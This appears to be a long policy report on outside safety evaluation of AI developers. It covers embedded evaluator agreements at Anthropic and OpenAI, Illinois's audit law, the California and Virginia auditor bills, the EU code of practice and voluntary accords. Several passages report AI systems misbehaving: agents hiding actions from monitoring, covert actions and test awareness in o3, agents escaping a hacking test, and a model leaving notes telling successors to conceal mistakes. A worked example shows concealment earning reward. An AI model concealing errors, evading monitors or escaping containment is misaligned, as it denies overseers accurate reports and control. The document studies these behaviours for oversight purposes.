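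The danger depends as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Last summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how the company monitored its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. An outsider who could only send questions to a finished model could not have found that weakness, because it was in OpenAI's monitoring system.

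Apollo's remaining reason is that models may recognise a test and behave better during it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo taught the model o3 to reason about rules against scheming before it acted. The rate of covert actions, in which the model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But OpenAI warned that models' growing ability to recognise tests might confound the results. An evaluator who tests only the final version can't tell how much of the drop is real. With checkpoints from throughout training, an evaluator could check whether the model more often mentioned being tested as its covert actions became rarer. The evaluator could also read records of the model's ordinary work inside the company.

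Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* accepts that developers understand their own training far better than any visitor, but argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building a product. An outside group can gather those skills and use them at several companies. It can also read confidential material and publish only its conclusion. Apollo admits that sharing expertise this way works only if such assessments become normal, rather than a one-off arrangement with a cooperative developer. Apollo would benefit if they did, since its September post says it had already taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator.

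### Could a final test have caught the Hugging Face attack?

Apollo Research claims that testing the final checkpoint "could not have caught" the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This argument about timing is good if the main model in the attack was still in development, since a test just before its release would have come too late.

However, some of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR (2026) had evaluated the final checkpoint of that model in June, a few weeks before the attack. That the attack still happened after an outside evaluation fits Apollo's view, but it is weak evidence for it. METR used software tasks to measure how long a job the model can complete, not whether a group of agents will break out of a hacking test. A tester could have looked for that behavior by giving the finished model a difficult hacking exercise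 with an apparent way out, so "could not have caught" is too strong for GPT-5.6 Sol.

It is also uncertain whether embedded evaluators would have done better. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* explains that the agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a package-registry proxy, a server that passes software packages to isolated machines. An embedded evaluator might have missed the flaw too, but could have asked why the test environment had any route to the internet and who would get an alert if an agent used it.

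SC Media warns against lumping this summer's incidents together. In another case, the testing firm Irregular ran an evaluation for OpenAI in an environment that was supposed to be isolated but could reach the public internet. The model attacked a real website because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. The mistake was in Irregular's set-up, so more outside testing could increase this kind of risk unless evaluators' systems are also checked.

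### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the material would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Outsiders can instead read the material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (the design of its neural network).

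Each exclusion has an obvious justification, but each could also hide something relevant to safety:

- Customer data is private, but it contains the best evidence of how people misuse the model.
- Companies need to be able to talk to their lawyers in confidence. But if Anthropic ran an incident investigation through its lawyers, much of the record could be out of METR's reach.
- The architecture is valuable to competitors, but it affects how much a model's written reasoning reveals. If a new design let the model do more of its thinking without writing it down, an evaluator who didn't know about the change might put too much trust in the written part.

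Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Boero (2026) states in the headline of the French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company won't be able to silence the evaluators. That is right about their conclusions, but evidence can stay redacted even if METR disputes the redaction.

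Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can challenge the redactions publicly | None named in October |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

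SecureBio has the least access of the evaluators and the least freedom to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so there is a good reason to check SecureBio's text for dangerous details. But a right of approval also lets Anthropic block criticism that contains nothing dangerous. The redaction rules for the higher tiers would deal with the dangerous details without giving Anthropic that power. Anthropic has also said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review, so SecureBio has something to gain from staying on good terms with the company while it writes.

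Accenture's role is less clear. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on September 18 that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. Faculty is to evaluate and attack models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. The announcement describes embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's, which lets them observe models during training and talk directly to staff. But by mid-October only METR had access like that. Anthropic told Reuters that its other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

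The same announcement admitted that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements on November 16, the same week California sued the company over what the state called a "loss of control" in some 80 incidents. OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi quote what OpenAI expects from each assessor.

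| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can use | Who reads the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, flagged behaviour, some researchers | The public, in two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly the monitoring of models | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records | The terms OpenAI announced focus on access; it expects assessors to report publicly |
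| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | The tests themselves, as the subject of the work | As for METR |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. OpenAI chose the run that METR studies, but METR can set its own priorities within it and design its own searches and experiments. At the time of the announcement, there was only a preliminary agreement for METR's second assessment, on monitoring.

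Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. It is mainly meant to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks it looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. Still, finding faults for a developer to fix is a different job from telling the public whether the developer's claims are true.

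More is known about OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine Apollo's four claims about subversion, which cover training, evaluations, internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says they can get evidence including code, datasets, and training results with the model's reasoning and rewards where available. They can also send questions to checkpoints.

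Access covers only the claims, models and periods that the two sides agreed on. OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or when providing it isn't technically feasible. It has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers consider the programme far short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service. The assessors therefore have less access than a typical employee, who can use Slack and isn't limited to discussing work with colleagues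 on an approved list.

thezvi is pleased that OpenAI chose credible assessors when nobody forced it to, but he concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment. He notices that OpenAI linked them to the voluntary White House accord and didn't mention the September pledge. He takes this as a sign that the company may be backing away from the stronger promise, though he hopes that he is wrong.

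OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that assessors were getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that mattered most for the claims under assessment. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step. Starting small is also reasonable when outsiders could see some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

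Both accounts of November can be true. If the pilot is a first step, later agreements should add what this one lacks, such as access to Slack or free choice of whom to interview. But Altman's pledge was about employee-like access, and these terms are hard to describe that way. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer, which weakens the argument that a company can't offer such access until standards for it exist.

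### What employees say, and what OpenAI confirms

OpenAI selects the employees who may talk to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a safety concern might well decide not to approach them.

Apollo also can't use information from discussions with OpenAI employees in what it publishes unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

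Some rule of this kind makes sense, because an employee can misremember, exaggerate or know only part of the story, and a careful auditor looks for supporting evidence before publishing an accusation. But the company decides whether to confirm a statement about itself. If an engineer said that a manager dismissed a safety warning in a meeting where nobody took notes, Apollo would have no document to find, so publication would depend on OpenAI's confirmation. The right to disclose a refusal puts some pressure on the company, because "OpenAI declined to confirm this" looks bad in a public report. Disclosing the refusal is still a poor substitute for publishing the statement, since readers won't know whether the missing information was trivial or alarming.

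A better version might let Apollo publish a statement if two employees confirmed it separately, with OpenAI's response printed beside it. This would protect the company from gossip without letting it decide what gets published.

### Following one claim through Apollo's assessment

Take the claim that training did not incentivise subversion. UA.News reports that OpenAI found something troubling while training GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had started to write notes to its successors, telling them to conceal mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. Suppose Apollo finds similar notes in the records of a newer model. (The rest of this example is invented, including the figures.)

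1. **Settle the meaning.** Advice to hide errors probably counts as subversion in Apollo's sense, because developers can't correct errors they don't see. "Incentivise" also needs a definition. OpenAI never intended to reward concealment, but what matters is whether concealment earned higher scores.

2. **Search the records.** Apollo looks at 100,000 attempts at coding tasks. In 500 of them, the model had read a note that advised it to hide errors. Those attempts have an average score of 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.65 for other attempts at the same tasks.

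3. **Look for another explanation.** The notes also contain useful programming tips, which might account for the difference. Apollo therefore gives a checkpoint the same 200 tasks twice, once with the full notes and once with only the advice on hiding errors removed, and uses OpenAI's original scoring program. The average falls from 0.80 to 0.70. So concealment was earning points, probably because the program couldn't see the errors that the model hid.

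4. **Compare checkpoints.** Apollo gives the notes to an early checkpoint and a late one, 1,000 times each. The early one follows the advice to hide errors 20 times and the late one 110 times. This is what one would expect if training had strengthened the habit.

5. **Ask the staff.** An approved engineer says that the team noticed the notes months ago and postponed a fix. Apollo finds no record of this and asks OpenAI to attest to it, but OpenAI declines.

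6. **Agree on redactions.** OpenAI asks Apollo to remove the scoring program, the type of task and the exact scores, all of which it considers confidential. It can't ask Apollo to remove the finding because it is embarrassing.

Apollo could then publish its conclusion that the part of training it examined had rewarded subversion. It would add that readers couldn't check the size of the effect because of the redactions, and that OpenAI had declined to confirm an employee's statement. The finding would be useful even with most of the evidence behind it missing.

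If Apollo had found nothing, its conclusion would be much weaker. One clear case can disprove the claim, but confirming it requires evidence from the whole of training. A model could learn to be honest on coding tasks and still learn to deceive people on research tasks that Apollo never saw.

### Apollo's complaint about the scope

This difference became important in December. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of interpreting the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

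OpenAI could point out that the agreement always restricted access to particular models and periods. OpenAI had also split the work into two stages, so it might have been describing a limit on the first. But in its announcement it promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" for that stage, which is hard to reconcile with access to a single model. Three of Apollo's four claims are also about evaluations, internal use and detection, which can't be resolved with one model's training records. On the public evidence, Apollo's complaint is more convincing, though only the text of the agreement could settle the dispute. OpenAI could publish the clauses on scope without revealing anything about how it trains models.

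Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, the public might not have heard about the disagreement. Apollo had insisted on what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work, so if its final report has to be vague, readers will at least have some idea why.

### The argument over what evaluators can publish

In October, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared publishing findings could expose trade secrets. In a later Reuters report carried by NDTV, a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Another source said the main obstacle is that the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, knowing how much computing power a company used in a training run could help a competitor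 plan its own, but an evaluator may need that figure to explain how fast the company's models are improving.

The fear that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals applies especially to METR, which now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. During last summer's review, OpenAI escorted the METR and Redwood researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the building.

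OpenAI's terms have become more open over the year. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published post. After the summer review, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose that OpenAI had redacted it. Apollo's agreement lets it publish its own conclusions and explain how any redactions affect them.

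That is real progress, but OpenAI still decides how much of the evidence reaches the public. Tom's Guide noted in October that the oversight is voluntary and that the companies have considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate. The companies also choose the evaluators.

### First results, and what happens after a bad one

The clearest results so far come from work outside the new agreements. In November METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, based on interviews with employees and about 11 weeks of internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. Boston 25 News reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic called the work separate from the company's new programme for evaluators. The study therefore shows what METR can learn from internal data, but not how Anthropic will behave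 under the October terms.

Apollo has yet to publish its two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and detection. It didn't announce a start date, but even if its team began work on the day of the announcement, the four months would run until mid-March 2027.

Neither company has announced a duty to act on what evaluators find. The agreements, as Reuters, Apollo Research and OpenAI describe them, cover what outsiders can see and publish, but specify no findings that would oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to stop a training run, delay a release or fix a fault by a deadline. Anthropic insists that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, which is reasonable but also leaves the decision with the company. Apollo had warned in September about findings that have little influence on decisions.

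Companies may well act without being required to. After the summer review, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. It had good reason to, since those weaknesses could have let its own agents escape notice. But the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes when they published. Giving evaluators the right to return and test the fixes would be a small burden on OpenAI, and it would let the public learn whether they worked.

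Fixing a fault in training could be much more expensive. If Apollo found that a scoring program rewarded concealment, OpenAI might have to repeat weeks of training on thousands of chips while its competitors carried on. OpenAI could also accept the finding, let Apollo publish it, and release the model without retraining it. This would not break any term that either side has announced.

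## Laws and public commitments that call for outside assessment

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to give outside evaluators access, but neither has promised to act on the evaluators' findings. A law can require outside assessment and penalize companies that avoid it. Illinois passed such a law in 2026, and it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. California and Virginia started with the question of who should be allowed to audit. The EU has a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. The White House accord of September 2026 and the Paris call of November 2026 are voluntary.

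### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require them to hire an auditor. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that the earlier laws generally rely on developers to assess and report on themselves.

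The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company such as Safe Superintelligence could train a model that large and still not need an audit if its revenue stayed below $500 million.

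The Act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. This definition excludes harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine.

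From January 1, 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the section of the Act that sets these duties.

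The Act addresses all six questions that an audit protocol must settle, but leaves some of the answers to the developer.

| Question | The Illinois rule |
|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria? | The Act lists the topics, and the developer writes the framework and sets its own thresholds |
| Who may audit? | A third party with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety; neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
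| What may they see? | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes; the developer may insist on review at its offices and restrict note-taking and copying |
| When do they look? | Every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later |
| What becomes public? | A summary and a redacted copy of the report, within 30 days after the developer receives it |
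| Who pays? | The developer, but the payment can't depend on the result |

The audit report must describe whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also disclose the audit's method, the kind of information the auditor reviewed, everyone who took part, and any conflicts of interest they have. A lead auditor signs it. New York City's hiring law requires far less of auditors.

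Some terms are still vague. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", for example. An audit firm that owned shares in a developer would clearly have one, but it is harder to say whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic gives it one.

The right of access covers "materials", and the Act doesn't mention interviews or tests of the model. An auditor could reasonably argue that judging whether senior staff have real authority over safety requires talking to them. But employees may be nervous about those conversations. The Act protects safety staff who report dangers to state or federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate, but it doesn't list auditors. Other whistleblower laws might protect employees who speak to one.

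### Who sees the full report, and what happens after a bad one

The developer makes the redactions and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It doesn't have to disclose whether the auditor's conclusions depend on the removed material, though METR asks for this disclosure in its own agreements.

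The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General can request access to the report, but the developer may redact their copy in the same way as the one on its website. The state could therefore know little more than the public does. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the Attorney General could presumably try to obtain it in a lawsuit.

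The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the company's own framework. The maximum first penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest the rule covers, and would be trivial for the largest developers.

An unfavourable report is not in itself a violation, and the Act doesn't oblige the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations, delay a release or withdraw a model. But if the report describes a broken promise, the Attorney General can use it as published evidence to start an enforcement case. Nobody has that enforcement power under the evaluators' agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

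### A test that the company sets for itself

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model for biological risk before its staff use the model extensively. The framework classes a model as dangerous if it can guide a beginner through at least 60 per cent of the steps needed to make a virus. During the year the developer trains five models but tests two only after its engineers have used them for weeks. The auditor compares the test dates with the usage records, finds the delay, and reports a material deviation.

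Suppose the developer tests all five models on time and the best one scores 58 per cent. Many biologists would find that score alarming, but the auditor can still report that the developer complied, because the developer chose the threshold. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can have an unsafe model for the same reason.

However, the section that the auditor checks also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer announced that its model "gives beginners no meaningful help", the auditor would have to ask how that fits with a score of 58. The rule excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so a clumsy sentence in a blog post wouldn't violate it. Still, this rule is the Act's best legal basis for checking whether a safety claim is true, and auditors who only compare documents with procedures would leave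 it unused.

A yearly audit can also come too late for a model that the developer trains, uses internally and replaces between audits. The Act partly fills this gap by requiring developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they propose. Developers do these assessments themselves, and the public can't obtain them through freedom of information requests.

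The Act has no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and that the later start for audits gives people roughly a year and a half to build the expertise they need.

### California and Virginia start with the auditors

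The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* groups Illinois with California and Virginia. The coalition is a campaign group whose staff offered input on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones, so its account is sympathetic.

California passed two complementary laws. SB 813 calls for the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private bodies that would check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits.

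Illinois therefore requires developers to hire an auditor but has no official list to choose from. California will have a list, but its frontier law doesn't require developers to hire an auditor from it. A registry's usefulness also depends on what auditors must show to join it. If they only have to give a name and address, customers will learn from the registry who is in business but not who is competent.

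People in AI don't agree on what counts as an audit, which will affect who the Californian ban covers. A broad reading could cover a university group that spends a week trying to jailbreak a chatbot, while a narrow one could let a consulting firm avoid registration by selling an "assessment" instead.

Virginia is the least far along. HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how an existing or new agency could license independent verification organizations, and to recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned.

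There is no federal equivalent. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft from June with a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. The Illinois Act lets developers comply with a federal law instead, but only if that law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

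### How independent verification organisations would work

The Californian and Virginian laws borrow from a proposal for regulating AI through private bodies. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, describes the idea in order to attack it, but his summary is clear. It works like this:

1. **Public goals.** The government decides what outcomes it wants. It might require, for example, that a model give a beginner no more help with making a pathogen than a search engine does.

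2. **Licences.** The government licenses several IVOs. Each one works out its own way of testing whether a developer meets the goals.

3. **Opt-in.** A developer that wants to take part picks a licensed IVO and asks for a certificate. A developer can also stay out.

4. **Legal benefit.** A certified developer gets partial protection from certain kinds of lawsuit if its model causes harm.

5. **Loss of licence.** If an IVO doesn't ensure that its clients meet the public goals, the government can take away its licence.

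Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would spare legislators from having to write tests. Legislators work slowly and most are not engineers, and a test written into a statute could be useless by the time the statute takes effect. An IVO could change its tests the week after a new jailbreak appeared. Several IVOs would also compete, and in theory the one with the best science would win. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance non-profit Fathom, argues that this arrangement could "insulate the facts" from politics.

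In 2023, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar system, which they called a regulatory market, and they have since updated it. Unlike Fathom's version, their original proposal had governments require companies to buy regulation from a licensed private regulator, so a company couldn't opt out, and it let those regulators impose meaningful penalties. Scholl objects that under Fathom's version, an IVO's only serious penalty is to refuse a certificate, which means losing a paying client.

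SB 813 was originally much closer to the full model. Under the version introduced in 2025, a developer could have used a certificate as a defence when sued over an injury or property damage. The law that the Transparency Coalition describes keeps the private verifiers and a state role in helping to set their standards, but the coalition's description doesn't mention the opt-in certificate or the protection from lawsuits. So California has kept the part of the model that almost everyone agrees on, and the most controversial part has yet to be tried.

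### The objection from credit rating agencies

Scholl's argument is that developers would shop around for the most lenient verifier. He thinks this because it has happened before, in finance.

Before the crash of 2008, banks packaged loans and paid credit rating agencies to grade the packages. Investors took the top grade, AAA, to mean a package was among the safest they could buy. If an agency's analyst thought a package didn't deserve AAA, the bank could take it to a more lenient competitor. An honest agency would have lost business immediately, while a lenient one faced penalties that were perhaps ten years away and too small to threaten it. The government also certified the agencies, as it would IVOs.

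The sums for an IVO could be similar. Suppose a lenient IVO keeps a client worth $2 million a year that a strict one would have lost. If its leniency contributes to a disaster after ten years, the IVO will already have earned an extra $20 million. Scholl mentions that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, faced a fine of $745,000. A fine of that size would equal less than 4 per cent of the IVO's extra income.

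Losing its licence would hurt an IVO much more. But Scholl points out that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few of them are left. If three IVOs certified every frontier developer, a government might hesitate to close one of them for the same reason.

He also doubts that customers would demand strict checks. Someone who buys a building wants good fire safety because their own building would burn. A business that buys AI might prefer a lightly checked model with more features, because most of the victims of a catastrophe would be other people.

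One remedy is for the government to assign verifiers at random, so that developers can't choose their own. Scholl replies that this would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. That doesn't seem to follow, because a government could assign more work to the IVOs whose tests had found the most problems. They would then compete to please the government instead of the developers, though this would be a different system from the one Fathom proposes.

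The comparison with rating agencies may even be too favorable to IVOs. People notice when loans go bad, and they can eventually compare the agencies' grades with the losses. If a verifier wrongly certified that a model could not help with bioterrorism, the error might never be discovered, or might be discovered only after an attack.

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* is the closest thing to a reply to Scholl, though not a direct one. It acknowledges that the people who check AI currently have no shared rules on independence and often do other business with the companies they might check. It recommends codes of conduct, agreed standards of practice, accreditation, and clear liability rules, like those that older professions built, often after a scandal or crash. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN tells Fathom that paid evaluators will always look less than impartial, so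 somebody has to oversee them and hold them all to the same rules.

This answers part of the objection. An accreditor could catch an IVO that employed nobody who understood biology, or that owned shares in its client. It would be less likely to catch one that employed qualified people but quietly chose easy tests, unless it regularly reran some of those tests itself.

Making IVOs liable might do more to discourage leniency, because the victims of a disaster could sue an IVO that had certified a model carelessly. Fathom doesn't want to shield anyone from the consequences of shoddy work, but it warns that open-ended liability discourages people from becoming evaluators. It also considers the question of who should pay when a certified system causes harm almost entirely unresolved. Until someone answers that question, Scholl has the stronger argument, at least on the legal benefit. A lenient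 certificate that protects a developer from lawsuits is worse than no certificate, because the public loses a remedy and gains very little information.

Illinois also lets developers choose and pay their auditors, so they can shop around. This would do less damage in Illinois, since an audit there doesn't protect anyone from being sued.

### The EU's code of practice

Cooley groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the laws that rely on developers' own reports. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, calls for more than self-reporting. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

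Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are binding. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies, while a company that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission in some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $600 million, far more than the Illinois penalties.

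A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. A developer that releases a slightly smaller version of an assessed model probably doesn't need new outside tests.
- The developer looked for qualified evaluators early on, for instance with a public call that stayed open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. It then has to take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

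The second exception is sensible while there are so few evaluators, but it could be abused. A developer could offer terms that no serious evaluator would accept and then report that it had found nobody. The Commission's AI Office would have to examine the terms offered as well as the outcome of the search.

Evaluators are qualified if they have significant expertise in the risk and technical experience testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time. Depending on the test, access can include the model's written reasoning, its internals, and a version with few or no safeguards. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests, the same figure as AEF-1. Without the evaluators' permission, the developer may not store or analyse what they type into the model, so it can't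 train the next model on their questions.

The code links tests, mostly the developer's own, to stages of development. Signatories decide in advance when to run lighter evaluations, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power or when more staff get access. The full assessment, which involves outside evaluators, happens before the model goes on the EU market, so those evaluators might never test a model that a company uses only internally. After release, signatories also give some independent evaluators free access to the model to look for risks that the earlier tests missed.

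The AI Office receives a report on each model, with the outside evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows, or an explanation of why there are none. The public gets only summaries, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. This is less than Illinois will publish, but the EU's regulator should see more than Illinois's.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the AI Act.

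### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. According to Desai, it calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check whether those controls work. The company's own teams then deal with the problems, and an independent committee of its board oversees the findings and the response.

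The board committee is a useful addition, because a company will find it slightly harder to ignore findings that its directors have seen.

But the accord doesn't define independence or set rules for handling conflicts of interest. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then evaluates them. ISO's rules for certifiers would bar that firm from the evaluation. Under the accord, a signatory that hired it for a two-week review of a single product could claim to have met its commitment, and so could one that gave three unconnected organisations six months and full access to its records.

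She also considers what happens if an evaluator finds a serious security flaw and the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the scope of the work. The accord gives the evaluator no way to appeal. Because it is voluntary, it also doesn't penalize companies that never hire an evaluator.

### The Paris call

President Macron brought together governments, AI companies and researchers on November 9, 2026, partly by video. The French presidency published the meeting's closing statement as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' version, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), argues that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

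Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), a Turkish report based on an announcement from the Canadian prime minister's office, lists who signed:

- the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- four civil society groups: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri

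Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also counts Japan, which took part in the meeting but isn't on that list. The Canadian technology site BetaKit notes that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier.

*Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (ABC Color, Paraguay, 2026) gives the fullest account of the promises. Developers of advanced models promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate the models, and to have a way to shut them down. The signatories will also create a common framework for assessing risks, building on the work of the International Network, the group of public institutes behind the guide to automated testing. The framework will focus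 on cyberattacks; nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks; and loss of control.

They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, which no other available measure would do. If Anthropic and OpenAI both published results from the same biology test in the same format, a reader could compare them without working out how two different harnesses affected the scores. The exception for sensitive results makes sense for a jailbreak that still works, but a company could be tempted to apply it to any embarrassing score.

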